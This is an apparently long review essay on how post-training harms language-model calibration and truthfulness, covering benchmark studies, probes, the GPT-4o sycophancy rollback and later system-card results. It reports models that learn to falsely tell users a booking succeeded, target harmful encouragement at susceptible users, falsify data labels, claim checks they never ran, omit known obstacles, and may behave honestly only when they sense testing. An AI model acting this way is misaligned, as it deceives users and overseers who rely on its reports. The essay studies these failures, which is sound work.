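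A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful confidence. This model got 54.2% of the questions right, so if it had given every answer a confidence of 54.2%, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence scores wouldn't have helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, a measure that Steyvers and colleagues used for human judges. For this model it was 83%, so the confidence scores ranked the answers fairly well even though they were poorly calibrated.

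### Six models before and after tuning

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 made the effect of post-training on calibration widely known. It gave an ECE of 0.007 for the base model on part of MMLU, and 0.074 after post-training. Few developers have published such figures since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine later models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

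Later evidence therefore comes mostly from open models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU. The tuned models had gone through their developers' whole post-training. Developers also wrap conversations in a chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, and this format might itself affect confidence. The researchers therefore ran each tuned model both with the format and with the plain prompt they gave the base model. They read confidence from the probabilities of the four options:

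| | Base: accuracy, ECE | Tuned, plain prompt: accuracy, ECE | Tuned, chat format: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8%, 0.066 | 68.8%, 0.118 | 69.1%, 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0%, 0.057 | 78.6%, 0.080 | 79.3%, 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7%, 0.043 | 69.8%, 0.240 | 73.0%, 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4%, 0.040 | 82.1%, 0.113 | 83.2%, 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5%, 0.062 | 57.0%, 0.384 | 58.1%, 0.421 |
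| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0%, 0.103 | 74.4%, 0.223 | 74.5%, 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points, from about 0.06 to 0.19. The chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. Calibration worsened in all six models, but only slightly in Llama 3.1 70B, while the small Gemma model's ECE grew sixfold. The harm therefore probably depends on how a developer tunes a model.

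Asking the models for their confidence led to the same conclusion. With the plain prompt, average ECE rose after tuning from 0.10 to 0.27 for a true-or-false question, from 0.39 to 0.55 for percentages and from 0.34 to 0.45 for phrases. These errors are larger partly because the test was harsher, as the researchers asked about all four options in turn, including the three wrong ones. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. When the prompt used the chat format and presented each option as the model's own answer, they added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method.

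### Answers presented as the model's own

That last condition turned out to matter. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared two prompts containing the same question and the same answer. In one, the answer appeared as the assistant's earlier reply, and the user then asked about "your answer". In the other, the user's message contained both the question and the answer and asked about "the answer". The researchers call the difference an "ownership bias". The table gives the extra confidence, in percentage points, for answers presented as the model's own:

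| | True-or-false question | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, MMLU | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| Six open models, GSM8K | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Six open models, TruthfulQA | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

On MMLU, the prompt put each option in the assistant's turn whether or not the model favoured it, so the models had not chosen most of these answers. The position of the answer and the word "your" were enough to raise confidence.

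Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast this with sycophancy, which should raise confidence in the user's answers. The contrast is weaker than it seems because the user's message only listed an answer without endorsing it. A user who says "I think it is B" might still raise the model's confidence in B.

Anyone who asks a model to check its own work may be able to counter this bias by pasting the answer into a new user message. On MMLU, this cut average ECE from 0.61 to 0.43 for percentages and from 0.50 to 0.24 for phrases, which is lower than the base models' 0.34.

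### Which step does the damage

OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has public versions from each stage of its post-training. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, measured the ECE of the 7-billion-parameter versions on TriviaQA:

| | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
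| Stated probability | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |

The base model's token probabilities were better calibrated than those of any later version, with an ECE of 0.027 when Tan and colleagues had it score the finished model's answers. If that is a fair baseline, instruction tuning caused most of the loss of calibration, and DPO and verifiable rewards each added a little. The model's stated confidence became better calibrated over the same stages, so a developer's conclusion about whether preference training helped or hurt calibration would depend on which measure they checked.

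Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 through the same stages and counted answers to which the model gave an average token probability of at least 95%. They used 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA:

| | Base | Instruction tuning | DPO | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 6.5% | 13.3% | 21.3% | 24.6% |
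| Confident and wrong | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Wrong answers as a share of confident ones | 4% | 8% | 12% | 13% |

Confident errors became almost 14 times as common. Much of that increase came from the model being confident roughly four times as often. The share of confident answers that were wrong (last row) is a better measure of calibration, and it roughly tripled. Answers with at least 95% confidence should be wrong no more than 5% of the time, a standard the base model met.

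The study's results should be read with some caution. One table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B falling from 55.3% to 45.6% after Meta's own tuning, while another shows it rising on both tests. Huang and colleagues also attribute most of the confident errors to changes in the models' weights rather than the chat format, but their counts support this for only one of three models, and by a narrow margin. Llama 3 8B made 18 confident errors before tuning. After tuning, it made 637 in the chat format but only 108 with the plain prompt. The chat format seems to matter more for these open questions than it did on MMLU.

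Xie and colleagues blame different stages. They argue that supervised training produces good calibration and that reinforcement learning and DPO undo it. The argument is easiest to follow for the question "Is this answer correct?" Suppose a model's answers to some kind of question are right 70% of the time, and nothing distinguishes the right ones. Let p be the probability of "Yes". Supervised training on the correct verdicts minimises

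−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7, the calibrated value. Reinforcement learning that pays 1 point for a correct verdict maximises

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

which is highest at p = 1. DPO stops short of complete certainty, but not by much. Its loss is lowest when training has raised the log-odds of "Yes" by log(0.7 / 0.3) / β. With the researchers' β of 0.05 that is about 17, which multiplies the odds by more than 20 million.

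To test this, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on seven benchmarks with each method:

| | Before | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.2% | 82.0% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| ECE | 0.163 | 0.034 | 0.135 | 0.117 |
| Right answer ranked above wrong one | 80.6% | 87.9% | 80.9% | 78.5% |

Supervised training was clearly the best of the three methods. The other two both lowered ECE, partly by raising accuracy, and only DPO made the ranking worse, although the abstract says that both "degraded confidence reliability". The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence that supervised training can repair calibration than it is of what first harmed it.

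The result is compatible with the damage that instruction tuning did to OLMo 2, because the two kinds of supervised training used different examples. Xie and colleagues took correct labels from the benchmarks' training sets and included judgments of whether the model's own answers were correct. Ordinary instruction data lacks these judgments and shows people or stronger models answering confidently, often from knowledge that the trained model doesn't have, which is the problem Gao described. Supervised training matches a model's probabilities to the training examples, so it produces good calibration only if those examples reflect how often the model is right.

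### Verifiable rewards, confidence and abstention

Training with automatic checks of correctness avoids the biases of human judges, but it can still increase overconfidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with a reward for correct answers. Its average confidence on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence error, which is ECE computed only from groups in which confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The second increase is less certain than the first because the test has only 30 problems, which the model answered eight times each.

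They had a good reason for leaving out the other groups. Ordinary ECE can fall during such training just because the model gets more answers right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), researchers trained the finished OLMo 2 7B further on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Accuracy rose from 16.4% to 61.7% and ECE fell from 0.79 to 0.38. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have risen from about 95% to nearly 100%. Its confidence also became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, the model was more confident in the right one 51% of the time. On other tasks, accuracy rose by 3 points and ECE stayed at 0.48. The researchers also tried adding a reward for calibrated confidence, one of the fixes discussed in the section on training for accuracy.

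Rewarding only correctness does not protect against overconfidence, because a model gains nothing by keeping some probability on a plausible alternative. Ma and colleagues offer a proof that such a reward makes a model put all its probability on one response. That conclusion is too strong, since a model that spreads its probability over many correct responses gets the same reward.

Models also abstain less after tuning, as Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading would predict. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They then gave the models problems that were unanswerable because information was missing, and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the unanswerable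 problems in one set before training and 8% afterwards. Across four models and three sets of questions, the refusal rate after training was below 10% in 11 of 12 cases.

In one of these problems, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 and 7/17. In the original version, the integers start with 1, so only one answer is possible. Without that detail, there are many possible answers. The trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers, which isn't stated in the problem, and answered 37.

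The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now declined 85% of the unanswerable problems in the first set, and 99% in a set of unanswerable factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Its accuracy on ordinary maths tests fell by up to 7 points. The smallest model hardly learned to decline with this share of unanswerable problems. Shi and colleagues tested answerable questions only in maths, so the 99% may partly reflect a tendency to decline factual questions whether or not they can be answered.

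### Looking for the truth inside the network

Poor calibration after tuning could mean that the model has lost information about how reliable its answers are, or only that its output no longer reflects that information. Tan and colleagues' results for OLMo 2 support the second explanation. A language model computes each token from its final internal state, a long list of numbers. The researchers fitted a linear map from the tuned model's final states to the base model's states for the same text, then read confidence from the converted states. On TriviaQA, this reduced the tuned model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.212 to 0.031, although the map's training data contained no correct answers. The method worked less well on Natural Questions, where ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.27. The base model's own ECE there was 0.23, so a base model's calibration also depends on the test.

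Information about truth may survive in the same way. To look for it, researchers use a probe, a small classifier that they train on a network's internal states. They feed the network true and false statements, record the state h for each, and fit

P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

where the weights w and the constant b are what the probe learns. If it sorts new statements correctly, the states contain information related to truth. That doesn't show that the network uses this information when it writes an answer.

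Tuning doesn't generally appear to remove this information. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that truth probes made fewer errors on the instruction-tuned, DPO and final versions of Olmo 3 than on the base model. This held for both the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, whatever the number of labelled examples.

Sycophantic answers are harder for probes to recognise. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on statements whose truth depends on definitions, facts, logic, fiction or ethics. A probe trained on one kind worked well on the others. They then asked models science and maths questions, first alone and then with a user's biography (such as having a doctorate in mathematics) and preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a sycophantic lie. For Llama 3.3 70B,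 probes trained on the other kinds of truth did little better than chance at separating these answers from honest ones.

The base models showed less of this separation. Probes trained on ordinary statements ranked an honest answer above a sycophantic one 74% of the time in the base versions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. After tuning, they did so 59% of the time in the smaller model and 62% in the larger. A probe trained on all kinds of examples, including sycophantic ones, still worked well on the tuned 70-billion-parameter model. Ying and colleagues conclude that tuned models do represent their own sycophancy, but in a form increasingly unlike other falsehoods. They suggest that this might help explain why tuned models are more sycophantic.

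A mathematician's opinion is evidence, so a model that switches to it may now represent the new answer as true. A truth probe would then be right not to flag the answer, and the probe trained on sycophantic examples could be detecting that the model had deferred to someone, not that it was saying something it represented as false. The experiment can't distinguish such a change of mind from a lie, because it defines a lie as a departure from the model's first answer. A change of mind would be less likely on questions where the user is plainly wrong and the model was originally certain.

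Ying and colleagues also changed the models' internal states along the directions their probes had found. Moving along directions specific to one kind of truth made the models more confident in correct answers, but moving along the general direction made them slightly worse. The information that best identifies truth across subjects may therefore contribute little to producing true answers.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested a simpler case, whether models could recall information given earlier in the prompt. During 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, an Olmo 3 model's correct recall fell from 59% to 51%, while a probe's success at reading the same information from the model's internal state showed no clear trend. The information concerned the prompt rather than the outside world, but the result shows that a model can get worse at stating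 something that a probe can still find.

Tuned models seem to have some trace of the right answer in many of their confident errors about common facts, whereas their errors about obscure facts more often seem to come from not knowing the answer. Huang and colleagues looked at errors that tuned models made with at least 95% confidence and checked how highly the model ranked the first token of the correct answer. On TriviaQA, which has many common facts, that token was among the top five in 46% of Mistral 7B's errors and 56% of a Qwen model's. On PopQA, which has more obscure facts, the figures were 21% and 28%. A high rank is only weak evidence of knowledge, because many answers share a first token.

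There is no direct way to read a model's beliefs, so measures of dishonesty depend on a substitute. Liang and colleagues' index of indifference to truth, for example, used the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions to represent its belief, but tuning can distort those probabilities.

### From probabilities to users

A model can lose calibration on a multiple-choice test without changing its answers. Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 70% to its favoured option and 10% to each of the other three, and is right 70% of the time on such questions. If tuning squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, the favoured option rises to 94%. The model now overstates its chance of being right by 24 percentage points, but it chooses the same options, so its accuracy is still 70%.

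Poor calibration affects programs that act on a model's probabilities. Xie and colleagues built a system that searched for documents only when the model's confidence in a TriviaQA answer was below a chosen threshold. With the original Qwen model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because the model's confidence in most of the other answers was close to 1. After supervised training had improved the model's calibration, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%, so a developer could use the threshold to control how readily the system searched. The original model's confidence was still somewhat useful, since searching on the 25% of questions where it was lowest raised accuracy by 9 points, about half the gain from searching every time.

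Rewarding misleading behaviour may also leave results on these tests unchanged. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident language. The model's ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that chance could easily explain. The training was short, and before it the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three samples, so it may not have become very sycophantic. The test questions also contained no planted answers, so the test would not have detected a model that misled people only when they suggested something false.

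The best evidence that miscalibration misleads people comes from studies of how answers are worded. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and by Hosking and colleagues, people were less inclined to doubt answers that sounded confident. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite further studies in which people tended to act on wrong answers that sounded confident and to double-check right ones that sounded hesitant.

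Those experiments examine how wording affects trust, and the calibration studies examine how tuning affects probabilities. There is less evidence on how tuning affects wording. Leng and colleagues found that reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, which could train models to sound too sure. However, OLMo 2's stated confidence became better calibrated during DPO and training with verifiable rewards. Researchers could test how tuning affects wording and, in turn, trust by showing people answers from each stage of a model's training and recording which ones they trusted.

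## What deployed assistants have shown

Most of the experiments so far used small models, simulated customers or one narrow task. Assistants in public use have gone through a full training pipeline and answer whatever people ask, so they show which problems persist outside the laboratory. This evidence is harder to interpret, because companies change many things between releases, publish little about their training and choose most of the tests. In the clearest case, OpenAI added users' ratings to the training reward for a ChatGPT update, then withdrew the update in April 2025 because it flattered users. Factual errors have mostly become rarer on OpenAI's own tests, but o3, also released in April 2025, made up facts about people twice as often as the earlier model o1.

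### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI makes such updates by repeating the post-training. Its reinforcement learning combines rewards for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Staff test many small changes separately and then combine the promising ones. The April update combined changes involving memory, fresher data and the use of feedback. One of these changes added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

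Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift. An invented example shows how changes that are harmless individually can together favor flattery. Suppose the primary reward scores honest criticism of a business plan 1 point above flattery, and users' ratings score flattery 1.5 points above criticism. Three changes each move 15% of the total weight from the primary reward to signals that agree with users' ratings. With one change, criticism still leads by 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.625 points. With all three, flattery leads by 0.45 × 1.5 − 0.55 × 1 = 0.125 points, and reinforcement learning can amplify even a small lead.

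The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard test questions, including those for behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said that it "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. The company tested for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and a poor result would not usually have stopped a launch.

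OpenAI went ahead with the update because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a weak check on the update because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward used. A model trained to earn approval should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved. The expert testers' unease was better evidence because they judged the model by other standards.

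By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help where users discover that the advice was bad, as the shop experiments suggest, but not where they never find out. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems such as hallucination, deception and personality block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would also give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try updates early,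 and publish the known limitations of each update.

The case is good evidence that real users can approve of a model even when its behaviour has become worse, but weaker evidence that the thumbs-up data caused the problem. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish results for a version trained without the new reward. Its first statement also suggests that it had already used such ratings in some form. Neither statement gives factual error rates for the withdrawn version, so the case is clearer evidence of flattery and bad advice than of false answers.

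### Ratings from the person who asked

A hired labeller usually compares two answers to someone else's question, with written instructions on what to reward. A ChatGPT user rates a single answer to their own question and may have hoped for a particular reply. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can often learn a good deal about the user from the conversation, but generally has no information about the labeller.

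Reinforcement learning can favour different answers for different prompts. Suppose that encouraging a harmful habit earns +1 from 2% of users and −1 from everyone else. If nothing in the prompts distinguishes the two groups, encouragement earns 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 on average, and training suppresses it. If the prompts reveal which group a user belongs to, encouragement earns +1 in conversations with the 2%, and training favours it there, however small the group, though a smaller group gives the model fewer examples to learn from.

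Williams and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B Instruct and users simulated by other language models. These users wanted support for a harmful habit, advice on a risky decision, agreement with their politics or help with a booking. Thumbs-up data doesn't come in pairs, so the researchers used KTO, a relative of DPO that makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely. They repeated the cycle of conversation, rating and training several times. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in every setting, although the starting model had had safety training and had behaved well in most of them.

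The booking task is the most relevant to truthfulness. The booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to continue without mentioning the error, or to talk the user out of the trip. Lang and colleagues' installation example has the same structure, but with a log instead of a conversation.

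Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users susceptible in the conversations about harmful habits. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage the habit with them and respond appropriately to the rest. It could do so even when the prompts didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the damage. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests, and when 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the scores but did not stop the harmful encouragement. A sycophancy test at launch, like those OpenAI has now promised, might therefore have caught the April update, which flattered people so widely that the problem was obvious within days, but would be less likely to catch a model that misled only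 a few people.

These experiments show how training on user ratings can go wrong, but not how often it does. All the users were simulated, and in most of the settings, every user was assumed to be susceptible. Ratings were the only reward, whereas OpenAI used them alongside other signals. Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues' study as supporting evidence from real people, but they wrote before a reanalysis weakened the evidence from its reading experiments.

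### More attempts, more errors

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, a document that describes its safety tests. OpenAI's *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) compares these two reasoning models with o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people:

| | Right | Hallucinated | Neither | Hallucinated share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
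| PersonQA: o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| PersonQA: o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| SimpleQA: o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| SimpleQA: o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% |
| SimpleQA: o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% |

OpenAI published only the first two columns. The others are based on the assumption that both are shares of all questions and that the remainder are abstentions. The card doesn't state this, but if both were shares of attempted questions, each pair would add up to 100%.

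On this reading, o3 attempted 29 more of every 100 PersonQA questions than o1 did, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, o3 scores higher than o1 only when c is below 12/17, or about 0.7. A user who thinks a false statement about a person is as bad as a true one is good would therefore be better off with o1. The two models were much closer on SimpleQA.

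OpenAI attributes o3's results to the model making more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, and says the cause needs more research. It attributes o4-mini's results to the model's smaller size, since small models store less knowledge. Training that gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer would produce a change like the one from o1 to o3. But OpenAI trained both o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning and has not said what it did differently.

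Outsiders also can't inspect the questions because PersonQA is internal to OpenAI, as Willison (2025) noted in *21st April 2025*. He doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines. The card also doesn't specify whether the models could search the web. They probably couldn't, since finding the answers online should have raised o3's SimpleQA score well above 49%.

### Counting errors in ordinary conversations

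For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI measured errors on prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing switched on. Its chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives the first three columns below:

| | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
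| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 without long reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |

The last column can be calculated from the others if the percentage of wrong claims covers all answers together. It helps show whether a model became more accurate or just said less. The reasoning version of GPT-5 made about 70% fewer wrong claims per answer than o3 and only 6% fewer correct ones, so its lower error rate didn't come mainly from making fewer claims. The other version made 38% fewer wrong claims per answer than GPT-4o but also 13% fewer correct ones. The chart has no separate figure for abstentions, and an answer that only declines contains no factual claims to count.

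OpenAI later repeated this kind of test and got different results for the same model. The figures for GPT-5.2, reported by the news site Aigazine, come from thousands of prompts resembling real conversations, graded by an AI with web access. In this test, 1.1% of claims from GPT-5 with reasoning were wrong, a quarter of the earlier figure, but 7.3% of its answers contained a major error, more than before. The prompts, the grader or the definition of an error must have changed, so the two sets of figures can't be combined into a single trend. In the newer set, GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than GPT-5, with 1.5% of claims wrong and major errors in 8.8% of answers. GPT-5.2 did better than both, at 0.8% and 5.8%.

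Announcements in 2026 mostly gave relative improvements. GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance, according to FeedBagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*. In August, an updated GPT-5.6 Sol gave answers with at least one factual error about 68% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant, according to van Weelie's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026).

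These figures cannot be combined into an overall 85% reduction, because the first counts claims on high-stakes subjects and the second counts whole answers. Relative reductions also don't show the starting error rate. A 68% reduction could take the rate from 20% to 6.4% or from 1% to 0.3%, a difference that would matter to a doctor relying on the answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a harder set of conversations, in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. It measures how often a model makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both, especially at low reasoning settings. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be far higher than in ordinary use. The card doesn't say whether the models could search the web.

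Choosing conversations this way also favours new models. Suppose two models each make errors on 10% of prompts, but on different prompts. On a set made up of the older model's errors, the older model would have an error rate of 100% and the newer one 0%. Real models share many of their errors, so the advantage is smaller. Its size in this test depends on how many of the reported errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol. TruthfulQA had a similar bias against GPT-3. Users also report only the errors they notice. Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update of two smaller models, lists this as its only hallucination test.

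Length can distort the grading as well. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, longer answers have more chances to satisfy the marking criteria, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. GPT-5.5's answers were longer, and its score fell from 57.2 to 51.8.

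Anthropic reports uncertainty separately on one of its tests, 100Q-Hard. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the company's results for its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model answered 60.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, and was unsure about 12.9%. If the remaining 27.0% were wrong, about 31% of the answers it attempted were wrong. Mythos Preview also scored 70.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a Google test derived from SimpleQA, and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 economically important fields.

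### False reports about the model's own work

Assistants in 2026 also carry out tasks, and users rely on the assistants' reports of what was done. To test whether these reports are honest, OpenAI gives a model a task that normally needs a web search, disables the search tool and checks whether the final message mentions the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, Sol made false claims, such as reporting checks it had not run, four times as often as Astra. Both tests left out the standing instructions that discourage such claims in OpenAI's products, so users should see fewer of them.

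Apollo Research, an outside group, found an even larger difference. It gave the models a simulated research task and looked for falsified data labels. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. But in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. A model that is honest because it expects a grader to be watching would get the same low rates. Apollo concluded that these rates were not substantial evidence about the model's behaviour in general, partly because it had only three days for testing.

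Progress since then has not been steady. In September, OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data, according to Constantin (2026) in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on their system card, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that both behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. Counting false claims would not catch such omissions, since a report that leaves out an obstacle may contain no false sentence.

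Public tests and users' impressions of GPT-6.2 Astra also diverged. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园) reports in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) that the model scored 62 on an index of general ability by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Developers who tried it nonetheless complained of instability, poor communication and more hallucinations. Eight minutes after its release, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called it basically unusable.

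Neither kind of evidence gives an error rate. The index combines many abilities, so a model's score can rise even as it makes more false statements. The complaints come from people who chose their own prompts and didn't count their successes, and eight minutes is too short for a careful trial. The complaints are still worth testing properly, because the expert testers' vague unease about GPT-4o proved better founded than the favourable scores.

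### Changes between releases

Comparing two products can show that one makes fewer errors, but it rarely shows why. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour to changes throughout its training, from the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. No published test shows the effect of any one of these changes alone. A fall in factual errors might come from better rewards, a larger model, more reasoning, better use of search or a combination of these.

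The same model name can refer to different versions. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in August 2026, the July version stayed in use under the same name in Codex, its coding product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the update, distinguishes the two versions by month. The 68% reduction applies to the August version, so a programmer using Codex would not have benefited from it. Older models also change after release. In its card for o3, OpenAI notes that the o1 figures come from that model's latest version and may differ from those at launch.

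Outside researchers can measure some of what the developers leave out, for example by running Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests on current products. But products change so quickly that a study that takes three months may describe models that most people no longer use. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two smaller versions on 22 September, an update to the smaller versions on 7 October and GPT-6.2 on 17 November.

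Outsiders also can't retrain a product with one reward removed, which they would need to do to identify a cause. OpenAI tests many of its training changes separately before combining them, so it may already have made such comparisons. For the April 2025 update, the useful test would be to compare two versions of GPT-4o that differ only in the reward from users' ratings, measuring separately how much people liked the answers and how many were true.

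## Attempts to train for accuracy itself

Researchers can retrain small open models with a different reward. If two copies of a model differ only in their reward, any difference in truthfulness comes from the reward. Researchers have replaced approval with automatic fact checks, stopped treating "I don't know" as an error, and scored how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Most of these changes removed many false statements, and some also added true ones. Several made answers less helpful or reduced the number of correct answers.

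### Fewer errors or fewer words

A model can appear more accurate because it says less. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models at Meta to decide whether posts broke a written policy. The models explained each decision, but the basic reward depended only on the final verdict. During training the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and automatic checkers found fewer factual errors in them. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the shorter explanations, which contain fewer statements that could be wrong, rather than to the models getting better at basing their reasoning on the policy.

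The number of false claims in an answer depends partly on its length. If 20% of a model's claims are false, an answer with 20 claims has four errors on average and an answer with five claims has one, although the model is equally unreliable in both. The percentage of false claims avoids this problem, but a model can lower it by leaving out everything difficult. Judging an attempt to improve accuracy therefore requires counting both true and false claims. When Becker and colleagues removed unknown claims from example answers, false claims fell by more than three quarters, but true claims also fell by half.

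### Preferring the more accurate answer

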